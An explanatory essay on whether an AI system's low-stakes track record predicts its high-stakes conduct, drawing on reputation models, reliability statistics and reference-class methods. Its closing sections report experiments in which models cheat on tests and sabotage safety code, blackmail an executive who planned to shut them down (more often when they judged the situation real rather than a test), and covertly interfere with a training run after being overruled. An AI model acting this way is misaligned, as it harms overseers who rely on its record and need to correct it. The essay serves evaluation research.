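Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone deciding whether to trust an agent whose motives are uncertain. The agent can demonstrate its reliability only through its actions, so it has an incentive to consistently provide accurate information or useful services, and people can sustain long relationships without a binding contract. But in some situations the agent benefits from exploiting the reputation it has built.

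Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, give a wartime example. German counter-intelligence captured radio transmitters from a Soviet spy network, the Red Orchestra, and kept using them to send Moscow accurate and important information, presumably to keep Moscow's trust until a false message would do the most damage. The plan didn't quite work, because the network's captured leader managed to warn Moscow.

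Their version of the game has many features in common with Sobel's. Each period runs as follows:

1. Chance sets the state of the world to 0 or 1, with equal probability, and only the adviser sees it.
2. The adviser sends a true or false message about the state.
3. The decision-maker picks a number from 0 to 1 and earns more the closer it is to the true state.
4. The decision-maker learns the true state, and therefore whether the adviser lied.

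A friendly adviser always tells the truth, while a hostile adviser wants the decision-maker's number to be as far from the truth as possible. A single lie reveals that the adviser is hostile, and a rational decision-maker will ignore all later messages and pick ½. A hostile adviser can therefore exploit trust only once and has to choose when. Morris (2001) writes in *Political Correctness* that, in Sobel's model and a later variant, the bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to invest in a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

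How much trust a true message should earn depends on whether a hostile adviser would have lied at that point. Suppose the decision-maker thinks the adviser is friendly with probability *p*, and a hostile adviser would lie with probability *r*. By Bayes' rule, a true message changes *p* to

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

If *p* is 20% and *r* is 50%, one true message raises *p* to 33%. If a hostile adviser would certainly have told the truth, *r* is zero and *p* stays at 20%, no matter how many true messages arrive.

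Salonen and Wiberg (1987) give an example of this in *Reputation Pays*. A board fills a post five times. Each time, it can appoint a dull candidate, worth 0.5 to the board, or an effective one, worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the opposite policy. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the effective candidate shares its preferences. If there were only one appointment, it would choose the dull candidate, because the effective one's expected value would be only a third.

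With five appointments, the board can do better by choosing the effective candidate, because even if he disagrees with the board, he will follow its policy for the first three periods to keep the post. A candidate who disagrees follows the board's policy half the time in the fourth period and his own policy in the fifth. The first three periods therefore provide no evidence about his motives, and the board's confidence that he shares its preferences stays at one third. It rises to one half only if he follows the board's policy in the fourth. The board was still right to rely on him in the first three periods. A record can be a good reason to expect the same conduct under the same incentives, even if it provides no evidence about conduct under different incentives.

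### When some periods matter more

Stakes play no part in that example, because every period counts equally. Other models give each period its own weight. Ettinger and Jehiel had people play a 20-period game in which the fifth period counted five or ten times as much as each of the others for both sides. In the main version, truthful machines made up 20% of the advisers. The rest were people who gained by misleading the decision-maker. These human advisers had to lie about half the time, but they could choose when.

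About 27% of senders told the truth four times and then lied in the important fifth period. This earned them more than other strategies because decision-makers trusted a clean record too much. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that many decision-makers reasoned as if a hostile sender were equally likely to lie in every period. On that assumption, four true messages raise the probability that the sender is a machine from 20% to 80%. Given how many senders waited until the fifth period to lie, the probability should have been below 50%. This mistake resembles the no-distinction problem, since the decision-makers applied one overall rate of lying to both important and unimportant periods.

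However, people didn't respond to the stakes quite as the theory predicts. Use of the tactic hardly changed when the fifth period counted ten times as much instead of five times, though it should have become more common. When the game ended right after the fifth period, only 5% used the tactic, although in theory the ending should have made no difference.

Morris finds another reason an unimportant period can be uninformative. He drops the assumption that a good adviser always tells the truth, and lets the first of two periods matter more or less than the second. A good adviser who wants to be believed later may avoid honest advice that would make her look biased now. If the second decision matters enough relative to the first, neither a good adviser nor a biased one conveys any information in the first period. An AI system whose minor tasks serve as a trial for high-stakes ones could be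 in a similar position, if it cared about being believed later.

### When betrayal pays

A simplified example, much cruder than Sobel's theory, isolates the condition for cashing in. Suppose an agent gains 1 in every period in which people trust it, and has a discount factor of 0.9, which means that it values each period at 0.9 times the one before. Keeping people's trust forever is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

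If the agent betrays them, it gets only what the betrayal yields. Betrayal therefore leaves the agent better off only if it yields more than 10.

Suppose the agent has done 8,000 tasks, and the greatest temptation among them was worth 6. An unfaithful agent would have behaved well on every task, so its record would be identical to a faithful agent's. A reviewer who began 70% confident that the agent was faithful should still be 70% confident. If the next task offers a temptation worth 12, the probability of betrayal is 30%, just as it would have been with no record. Adjusting for the difficulty or length of the tasks wouldn't help, because whether an unfaithful agent betrays depends on the size of the temptation.

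The threshold depends on what the agent expects. It falls to 1 if the agent knows this period is its last, for instance because its developer has announced a replacement. The prospect of a bigger prize raises the threshold, because it gives the agent more reason to wait. If every period brings a 2% chance of a prize worth 100, the agent will turn down any other temptation worth less than about 24. An unfaithful agent may therefore behave well at quite high stakes because it expects higher ones.

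Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find a similar result for a decision-maker who is secretly biased and depends on an adviser for information. Acting on the bias reveals it, and the adviser then stops sharing information. In a two-period version where the biased decision-maker's ideal choice is always 1 higher than the adviser's, good behaviour in the first period is worthwhile only if the second matters at least four times as much. So stakes that rise in steps can keep a biased party behaving well for a long time without removing the bias.

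### Stakes that vary at random

In most work given to AI systems, the stakes go up and down. In *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes*, Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022) study an agent that decides in each period whether to keep behaving well or stop permanently. A strong agent always continues, while a weak one continues only as long as it benefits from doing so. In their basic model, "stakes" means how much a good reputation is currently worth, so the temptation to stop is greatest when stakes are low. For example, an oil company may pay for environmental projects while oil prices are high and cancel them when prices fall.

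When stakes are high enough, even a weak agent always continues, so continuing doesn't improve its reputation. When they are lower, a weak agent gives up with some probability, and one that continues gains just enough reputation to make continuing worthwhile. After that, it will continue whenever stakes are at that level or higher, so continuing provides no new evidence until stakes fall to a new low. The agent's reputation therefore depends only on its starting reputation and the lowest stakes at which it has continued.

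The direction is reversed for online sellers. A dishonest seller gains by taking the money without delivering, and gains more on expensive goods. In this version, reputation depends on the *most* valuable sale the seller has honoured, and Gryglewicz and Kolb predict that fraud will occur at record-value sales. Suppose buyers think a seller is 60% likely to be honest, and a dishonest one would cheat half the time on a first $500 sale. By the same rule as for advisers, delivering the $500 item raises the probability of honesty to 75%. It stays at 75% if the seller then delivers 10,000 items worth $20 each. In a simple count of successful deliveries, nearly all the credit would come from the $20 items.

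The seller version is closer to the AI case, but an AI's track record is harder to interpret than a seller's. Buyers know the price of every item, so they know which sale tempted the seller most. A clinic may know how much harm each error would have caused, but not what the system could have gained, so it can't tell which past task tested the system's loyalty most, or whether any of them really tested it.

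Old evidence also loses value if the agent can change. Gryglewicz and Kolb consider an extension in which the agent's type may change privately after each period. A reputation above its long-run average then drifts down between periods, and the most extreme stakes the agent has survived no longer determine its reputation. An update to an AI system could be such a change.

In some versions of the basic model, a reputation can also become so valuable that a weak agent keeps behaving well at any stakes, and nobody ever finds out that it is weak. A reliabilist would not object to such an agent, whatever its motives. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know whether its incentives, or whatever else produces its good conduct, will stay in place on the tasks ahead.

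### Systems without stable aims

These models assume that the agent wants the same thing throughout, can tell what a betrayal would yield, and will give up small gains for larger ones later. Current AI systems may not meet these assumptions. A system with no memory between tasks may have little use for a reputation. An AI system's apparent preferences may also change with the wording of a request, and it is unclear what in it would act as a discount factor. Even the people in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, who had a clear goal and a simple game, didn't adjust to the stakes as the theory predicts.

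A clean low-stakes record is some evidence of faithfulness, because an agent that cares only about the present task would give in to small temptations and spoil its record. In the simplified example, turning down a temptation worth 6 rules out every unfaithful agent with a discount factor below about 0.83. Suppose a reviewer is at first 60% confident that the agent is faithful, and assigns a 30% probability to its being unfaithful with a discount factor of 0.5 and 10% to its being unfaithful with a discount factor of 0.9. The record rules out the 0.5 case, so the reviewer should then be 86% confident that the agent is faithful, and the probability of betrayal at a temptation of 12 falls from 40% to 14%. Further tasks with small temptations can't reduce that probability.

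But the argument against transfer requires only a real possibility that the system's conduct changes at some level of apparent stakes, and a record with no tasks above that level. The agent doesn't have to be patient or have aims, plans or an intention to deceive, because a habit could be enough. For example, an agent might learn in training to skip confirmation steps when a request sounds urgent, because quick fixes earned higher scores. It would then skip them most often when a live system was failing and a mistake would do serious damage. If evaluators noticed the pattern, they could treat urgent wording as another feature of a task and adjust for it. Until then, they would overestimate the agent's reliability on high-stakes tasks.

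Selection can produce a similar result even if no system plans anything. Suppose a developer tries many versions of a system and discards every one that misbehaves on a checked task. The remaining versions all behave well on tasks like the checked ones, but some may behave well everywhere and others only on such tasks. If the developer checked only low-stakes tasks, the records of these versions would look the same, just as the records of faithful and unfaithful agents do in the simplified example.

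A habit is probably easier to detect than a patient agent's strategy. Some minor requests sound urgent, so an agent with the habit would skip a few confirmations on those too. A system that misjudges the stakes would likewise misbehave on some minor tasks, but a patient agent that judges them accurately would have a reason to avoid such lapses. A low-stakes record is therefore more informative if there is independent reason to think the system has no stable aims of its own. The record alone can't provide that reason, because a patient agent would have produced the same one.

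## What a long low-stakes record can show about high-stakes failure

A track record is most informative when the system handles every task by the same process, each task is an independent trial with the same chance of failure, and somebody notices every failure. Hardly any real record meets these conditions, but they are worth assuming at first, because a claim that goes beyond the evidence when they hold is even less justified when they don't. An engineer makes this point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, and adds that people still claim great safety on "seriously inadequate amounts of evidence".

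### The best case

If a system fails each task with probability *p*, the chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. 300 clean trials give an upper bound of 1%, and showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 clean trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n* and the number of trials needed to about 47,000.

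A clinic that wants evidence that its system makes no more than one mistake in a million decisions about blood thinners would need three million decisions without a mistake. At ten decisions a day, that would take more than 800 years.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the clinic runs 300 patients' files through the system 100 times each, and the system always gives the same answer to the same file. That makes 30,000 runs but only 300 independent trials, so the bound is 1%, not 0.01%.

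The developer also cannot use the same tests both to choose the system and to estimate its failure rate. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a success rate measured on test data is an unbiased estimate of accuracy only if nobody used those data to pick the model. A version that fails 0.5% of the time has less than a 1% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. But if a developer tries 100 such versions and their results are independent, there is nearly an even chance that at least one will pass. The 3/*n* rule would then put that version's failure rate below 0.3%, when it is actually 0.5%.

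### Very high reliability

Engineers faced these numbers decades ago, when aircraft makers began to rely on software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that even the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours leaves about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

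They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge of a program should conclude after watching it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. On their way of representing ignorance, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours must first observe a billion, which would take more than 100,000 years.

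In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Running the tests faster than real time would help only if the system received inputs rarely. If it received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the wait would shrink to 16 days.

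An AI system that answers a few high-stakes questions a day could be tested on 30,000 invented ones overnight. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that someone has to check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. The invented questions would also have to resemble the real ones.

Finding and fixing faults didn't solve the problem either. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, increasing testing nearly twelvefold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain take longer to find because they rarely cause failures. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so an engineer who wants to rely on the repaired program has to watch it run for a long time again.

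The same argument came up again with self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which matches the 3/*n* rule. Their report, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concluded that some demonstrations would take hundreds of billions of miles and that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

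More modest claims need far less evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 91% chance of running for another 100 without failure. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, likewise aim for "more moderate, but useful, confidence" in a vehicle not yet in extensive use. (This Bishop is a reliability researcher, not the philosopher who devised the Sandra and Paula example.) A clinic could reason this way if it used its system for slightly more patients each month and the new patients were like the old ones.

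Anyone who wants more confidence than a test record supports has to bring other evidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who is willing to test for a thousand hours but wants even odds of a million hours without failure must more or less believe in the million hours before the test begins. When they looked back on the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they stood by its message but denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and on what people already know about similar ones.

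All these calculations assume that future use will be like past use. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini called it a truism that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others, and said that its record at one site could not be used to predict its reliability at another. Grote and colleagues describe the same restriction for machine learning, whose statistical guarantees cover only cases drawn from the same distribution as the sample. A record of 30,000 clean renewals bounds the failure rate on renewals, but whether it bounds the failure rate on anything else depends on the reference class.

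### Choosing a class as one chooses a model

*Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng 2009) proposes a method, developed for lawsuits, of balancing the size of a reference class against its fit to the case at hand. In Cheng's example, a woman gets cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. To make her earlier risk look low, she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The company points out that she smokes. If the jury took everything about her into account, the class would contain only her.

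Cheng argues that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. A very narrow class treats chance variation as a real pattern, and a very broad one misses real patterns, just as a curve can follow the points on a graph too closely or too loosely. Statisticians have criteria that score a model higher for fitting the data and lower for being complex, and Cheng thinks a court could use one of them to decide which side's class is better.

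One such criterion is Akaike's, usually written as

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here *k* is the number of failure rates to estimate, and *L* is the probability of the recorded outcomes under the best-fitting rates. Lower scores are better. The invented record of 10,000 tasks, with 48 failures in 9,600 low-stakes tasks, 19 in 380 medium-stakes tasks and none in 20 high-stakes tasks, gives these scores:

| How the tasks are grouped | AIC | Estimated failure rate at high stakes |
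|---|---|---|
| All together | 806.3 | 0.67% |
| Low / medium and high | 761.3 | 4.75% |
| Low / medium / high | 761.3 | 0% |
| Low and high / medium | 759.5 | 0.5% |

Putting all the tasks together scores much worse on the criterion than the other three groupings. Those three score within two points of each other, which statisticians usually consider a small difference, yet their estimates of the chance of failure on the next high-stakes task range from 0% to nearly 5%. The grouping with the best score merges high-stakes tasks with low-stakes ones, because 20 tasks without a failure are more likely at a 0.5% failure rate than at a 5% one. But the score measures how well a grouping fits all 10,000 tasks, and only 20 of them are high-stakes.

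Cheng's criteria can only compare proposed classes, and he says that nobody knows how to find the single best model. Comparing them is enough for a court, which has to decide between two parties, but a clinic can reject both the vendor's class and the customer's and collect more evidence.

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, replies that Akaike's criterion is respectable but only one option among several. He prefers to identify the relevant features, meaning those correlated with the outcome, and to use the class of cases that share all of them. When that class is too small, wider classes have to be combined, and he calls the problem of how to do so "unsolved". This problem arises for Venn's John Smith if nobody has figures for Englishmen with consumption. A clinic might be in the same position if it knew how its own system did on renewals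 and how other systems did on blood thinners, but not how its own system did on blood thinners.

The problem is easier to solve with many predictions to check. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that if two models disagree about a substantial share of a population, we can use the cases where they disagree to show that at least one is wrong, and to improve it. For example, 100 more high-stakes tasks would produce about five failures if the 4.75% estimate were right, and probably none or one if the 0.5% estimate were right. But the paper concedes that the problem remains for individual predictions. High-stakes tasks may also be too rare to settle the matter before someone has to decide.

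### Partial pooling

An evaluator can treat all tasks alike, assess each class separately, or do something in between. Popov's *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (2025) compares the two extremes for a fleet of self-driving cars. In his invented example, the cars drive 500 miles across five kinds of driving conditions without an accident. If all miles count alike, the cars look safer. If the evaluator estimates each condition separately, the cars look slightly safer in every condition, but they have driven in the worst condition much more than expected. That condition's expected share of future driving rises from 10% to about 23%, so the expected accident rate rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 per thousand miles.

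Popov's separate estimates assume that what happens in one condition says nothing about the others. *Partial pooling* relaxes this. It uses a *hierarchical model*, in which each class has its own failure rate but all the rates come from a common distribution, so the results in one class provide some information about the rest. In a simple version, the estimate for a class is

(failures in the class + k × m) / (tasks in the class + k),

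where *m* is the typical failure rate across classes and *k* measures how alike the classes are. (This *k* has nothing to do with the one in Akaike's formula.) The effect is like adding *k* imaginary tasks with the typical failure rate to every class. If the classes are nearly identical, *k* is very large and each estimate is close to *m*. If they have little in common, *k* is close to zero and each class depends on its own results.

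In the invented record, the low-stakes rate of 0.5% and the medium-stakes rate of 5% suggest a typical rate of 2.75%, and the gap between them suggests a *k* of about 25. The estimate for high-stakes tasks is then about 1.5%, which seems more sensible than the 0% estimated from the 20 clean tasks alone. The low- and medium-stakes estimates barely change because those classes have enough tasks.

But an estimate of *k* based on two classes is little better than a guess. Thousands more low-stakes tasks wouldn't improve it, because the estimate depends on how much classes differ, and there would still be only two to compare. The model also assumes that, before seeing the results, the evaluator has no particular reason to expect the high-stakes class to be worse than the others. Here the evaluator has one, since failures were ten times as common at medium stakes as at low stakes. Another tenfold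 increase would mean that the system fails half of its high-stakes tasks, which 20 successes in a row rule out. But a 10% failure rate remains possible, since it would produce such a run about 12% of the time.

### A lower limit on expected failure

Another approach is to keep several models and weight each by its probability, which the notes *Model Selection* list as an alternative to picking a single best model. This averaging shows the limits of a low-stakes record most clearly.

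Suppose that an evaluator considers two hypotheses about a system that fails 0.5% of its low-stakes tasks. The *same-rate hypothesis* is that stakes make no difference, so it also fails 0.5% of high-stakes tasks. The *coin-flip hypothesis* is that it fails half of them. The evaluator gives the same-rate hypothesis a probability of 95% and the coin-flip hypothesis 5%. The expected failure rate at high stakes is

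0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 50% = 0.475% + 2.5% ≈ 3%.

The evaluator is 95% sure that stakes make no difference, but the expected failure rate is still six times the recorded one, and nearly all of it comes from the coin-flip hypothesis.

Now suppose the system does many more low-stakes tasks. Both hypotheses give these tasks the same failure rate, so any sequence of low-stakes results is equally likely under either hypothesis. The results therefore leave the probability of the coin-flip hypothesis at 5%, just as true messages leave the probabilities unchanged when a hostile adviser would also have sent them.

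After a long run of successes, the evaluator might conclude that the failure rate at low stakes is well below 0.5%. On the same-rate hypothesis, the high-stakes rate would fall with it, and the 0.475% in the sum could shrink almost to zero. The 2.5% would remain, so no number of low-stakes successes can bring the expected high-stakes failure rate below 2.5%.

In general, the expected failure rate at high stakes is at least the probability that the system behaves differently there, multiplied by its failure rate if it does. A user who needs an expected failure rate below 1 in 10,000 must therefore assign a probability below 1 in 5,000 to the coin-flip hypothesis, under which the system fails half the time at high stakes.

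The 5% is made up, and someone who knows the system well may have good reason to choose a much smaller number. But the low-stakes record can't be that reason, because it doesn't change the probability of the coin-flip hypothesis. People who cite the record as if it settled the matter are in effect giving that hypothesis a probability close to zero before looking at any results.

### Evidence from high-stakes tasks

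High-stakes successes are far more useful, because the two hypotheses assign them different probabilities. A system that fails half of its high-stakes tasks has about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding at 20 in a row, while one that fails 0.5% of them has a 90% chance. Twenty genuine successes would therefore reduce the probability of the coin-flip hypothesis from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 18 million. Even five would reduce it to less than 0.2% and lower the expected high-stakes failure rate from 3% to about 0.6%.

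Milder hypotheses are harder to rule out. Suppose the evaluator's alternative is that the system fails 5% of high-stakes tasks instead of half. Such a system would succeed at 20 in a row about 36% of the time, so 20 successes lower the probability of this hypothesis only from 5% to about 2%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 86 successes in a row.

A system that fails 5% of the time does less damage than one that fails half the time, but it is much more likely to pass the test. If an evaluator starts out giving every alternative hypothesis the same probability, the expected harm from each one after *n* successes is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the failure rate on that hypothesis. This is greatest when *r* = 1/(*n* + 1). After 20 successes, then, the most expected harm comes from the hypothesis that the system fails about one high-stakes task in 21, or just under 5%.

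### When the low-stakes record does matter

The lower limit depends on both hypotheses predicting the same failure rate at low stakes. If their predictions differ even slightly, a long record can be strong evidence. Suppose a system that fails half of its high-stakes tasks would also fail 1% of its low-stakes ones, rather than 0.5%. We would then expect 96 failures in 9,600 low-stakes tasks, so a record of 48 would almost rule out the coin-flip hypothesis. If the system would instead fail 0.6% of low-stakes tasks, the same record would lower the probability of that hypothesis only from 5% to about 2%.

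Success at low stakes can also be a reason to expect more failures at high stakes. Suppose the clinic is 90% confident that its system makes one mistake in a thousand on both renewals and blood thinners. It assigns the other 10% to the system being specialised, meaning that it never makes a mistake on renewals but gets half of its blood-thinner decisions wrong. After 3,000 renewals without a mistake, the probability that the system is specialised rises to 69%, because only a specialised system would be sure to produce such a record. The expected failure rate on blood thinners rises from about 5% to about 35%.

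Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, describe a similar effect in their field's earlier work. They use *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which an assessor states only a few beliefs and the method finds the lowest confidence supported by any probability distribution that fits them. In one of their examples, the assessor believes only that a system is probably no less safe in a new situation than in the old one. Clean trials in the old situation at first raise the worst-case confidence about the new one, but after about 500 million trials they start to lower it. This is because the belief allows that the system is less safe in the new situation in exactly the cases where it did extremely well in the old one, as in the clinic's example.

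They get a better result by making the stronger assumption that, however safe the system was in the old situation, there is a probability φ that it is at least as safe in the new one. More clean trials in the old situation then never reduce confidence. With no trials in the new situation, the worst-case confidence that the system meets the required standard there can approach φ but can't exceed it. The old record can bring that confidence closer to φ, but it can't raise φ itself, which is the assessor's confidence that the new situation is no worse.

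If φ is 90%, the required failure rate is 1%, and the assessor starts with some confidence that the system achieves 0.1%, the ceiling is 90%. By their formula, 100 clean trials in the new situation would raise it to about 96%, and 300 would raise it to about 99%.

They had in mind improvements such as adding an independent monitor that can only prevent accidents, so φ might be high. There is less reason to expect a high φ when a clinic moves the same system from renewals to blood thinners, because nothing about the move is meant to make the system safer. The clinic would have a better case for a high φ if it also added a second check for blood thinners.

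### A safety case with a fixed rate of misconduct

The same-rate assumption also appears in arguments about whether an AI system is trustworthy at all. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, construct a deliberately naive *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. A company has built a coding assistant and wants to know whether it is *misaligned*, meaning that it has objectives the company doesn't want it to have. The argument runs as follows:

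1. Before testing, there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned.
2. A misaligned assistant would write insecure code on 1% of tasks, at random.
3. An aligned assistant would never do so, and the company would notice any insecure code.
4. The assistant completes 1,000 tests without writing any.
5. A misaligned assistant would have managed this with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.
6. So the odds that the assistant is misaligned are now less than 1 in 20,000.

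The arithmetic is correct. If the premises were true, a misaligned assistant would write insecure code about 100 times in its first 10,000 uses, but the company could be almost certain that it didn't have one.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 1% in premise 2. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on only 0.1% of tasks, it would pass all 1,000 tests about 37% of the time, and a clean record would leave a 27% chance that the assistant was misaligned. At that rate, a misaligned assistant would write insecure code about ten times in 10,000 uses.

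Changing the 1% to another number still leaves the more important assumption that the rate is *fixed*. The result fails if the assistant can behave differently in tests and in real use, which correspond here to low-stakes and high-stakes tasks. Kovařík and colleagues present the safety case to expose assumptions like this one, which are easier to overlook in an informal argument that a thousand tests would surely have revealed a problem.

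### Failures that nobody notices

Premise 3 hides another assumption, that the company notices every failure. As Kovařík and colleagues point out, evaluators may miss harm or attribute it to something else. If they notice a fraction *d* of failures, then

actual failures ≈ recorded failures / d.

Suppose that reviewers of the invented record noticed only one failure in five. The 48 recorded failures at low stakes would then mean about 240 actual ones, a failure rate of 2.5% instead of 0.5%. The 3/*n* rule becomes 3/(*dn*), where *d* is the share of failures that reviewers notice, so it would take about 150,000 trials with no recorded failures, instead of 30,000, to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. For the 20 high-stakes tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from about 14% to about 70%.

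Missed failures also weaken the evidence against the coin-flip hypothesis. If reviewers notice only one failure in five, a system that fails half of its high-stakes tasks will appear to fail a tenth of them, and will appear to succeed at 20 in a row about 12% of the time. Twenty apparent successes would therefore reduce the probability of the hypothesis from 5% to about 0.6%, whereas 20 genuine successes reduced it to 1 in 18 million.

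Reviewers may also notice a larger share of failures at some stakes than at others. If they caught every failure at medium stakes but only one in five at low stakes, the true failure rates would be 5% at medium stakes and 2.5% at low stakes. The system would then be only twice as likely to fail at medium stakes, not ten times, and most of the apparent effect of stakes would come from reviewers paying more attention. Conversely, high-stakes failures may be harder to notice. A doctor may spot an unnecessary renewal at the patient's next appointment, but if a patient has a stroke after the system wrongly stops a blood thinner, the doctors may attribute it to the patient's age.

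More tasks don't help to estimate *d*, because reviewers who miss four failures in five will keep missing them at that rate. Littlewood and Strigini noticed a similar shift in their 2011 retrospective. Faster computers had made it feasible to simulate very long tests, so the main doubt became whether engineers could trust the equipment that ran the tests and judged the results, rather than whether there were enough trials.

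An evaluator can, however, measure *d* directly by planting known errors among the system's outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. The evaluator can also take a random sample of the tasks the reviewers passed and examine it much more thoroughly. If reviewers had noticed 48 of 240 actual low-stakes failures, a thorough examination of 500 passed tasks would turn up about ten more.

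## Experiments on whether AI behaviour carries over between settings

If two AI systems fail equally often on minor tasks but only one behaves differently on high-stakes ones, evaluators cannot tell them apart by their low-stakes records. They need other evidence, such as experiments that compare what the same language model does in two settings. The more often its behaviour stays the same, the wider the class of past tasks evaluators can reasonably count towards its track record.

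### Misconduct that spreads from narrow training

The best evidence for wide classes comes from a model that was trained to behave badly in one setting and then behaved badly in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and didn't know about. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave hostile or harmful answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

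When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class, the model's answers to other questions stayed normal, although the code was much the same. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase. Its answers to other questions were then bad only after that phrase, so an evaluator who never typed it would have recorded no bad answers.

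Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) used more realistic training. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The researchers taught a model some ways to cheat on coding tests and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs. It learned to cheat and also began to do worse things that nobody had trained it to do. It cooperated with malicious users, and when asked to help with a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in about 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this other misbehaviour, even though the model went on cheating.

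Later studies found that misconduct does spread, but unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, call the spread "broad (yet uneven)" across test questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models trained on thirteen datasets. Deception rose most consistently, but models with similar overall rates of misconduct often misbehaved in different ways, and a low overall rate could hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect, but found it sensitive to trivial features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure the misconduct almost at once, but differences in response length largely explained this result.

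A clinic that catches its system falsifying minor paperwork shouldn't assume that the problem is confined to paperwork. But good conduct on paperwork may be weaker evidence of how the system would behave elsewhere. Suppose 10% of systems would misbehave on grave tasks, and 60% of those also cheat on minor ones, while 10% of the others do. Catching a system cheating on a minor task raises the probability that it would misbehave on grave tasks from 10% to 40%. Finding no cheating lowers it only to about 5%.

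In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers gave the cheating model ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. The model then behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so its record in chats would have been weak evidence of how it would behave as an agent.

### One model in several scenarios

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Many models tried to blackmail him. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. A track record drawn only from the runs it took to be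 tests would have understated its blackmail rate in the runs it took to be real more than eightfold.

However, the researchers didn't assign these conclusions at random, so something else about a run, such as a line of reasoning that took the threat seriously, could have produced both the conclusion and the blackmail. Better evidence comes from changing the model's internal state directly. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing a later model's internal signs of having recognised a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. That model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

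Their own study tested newer models in new scenarios, with 20 runs for each model. In one, an AI company's research agent has objected to a training run that would damage another model's ability to withdraw consent, and its managers have overruled it. In another, the founder of a failing company asks the agent on his laptop to tidy up records that show a suspicious $35,000 payment to him.

| Model | Interfered with the training run | Tampered with the founder's records |
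|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Some of the interference was open, as when an agent put the run on hold and told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 runs. In one, it replaced a file with zeros so that the training would appear to succeed but change nothing.

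Gemini and Grok look like opposites when the two scenarios are considered separately, but pooling the scenarios makes them look alike, with misbehaviour in 25 of 40 runs for Gemini and 22 for Grok. Grok's results would make sense if it mostly did whatever the user asked, which is right in the first scenario and wrong in the second. A stable disposition can therefore produce a good record in one class of situations and a very poor one in another, even when both classes are high-stakes.

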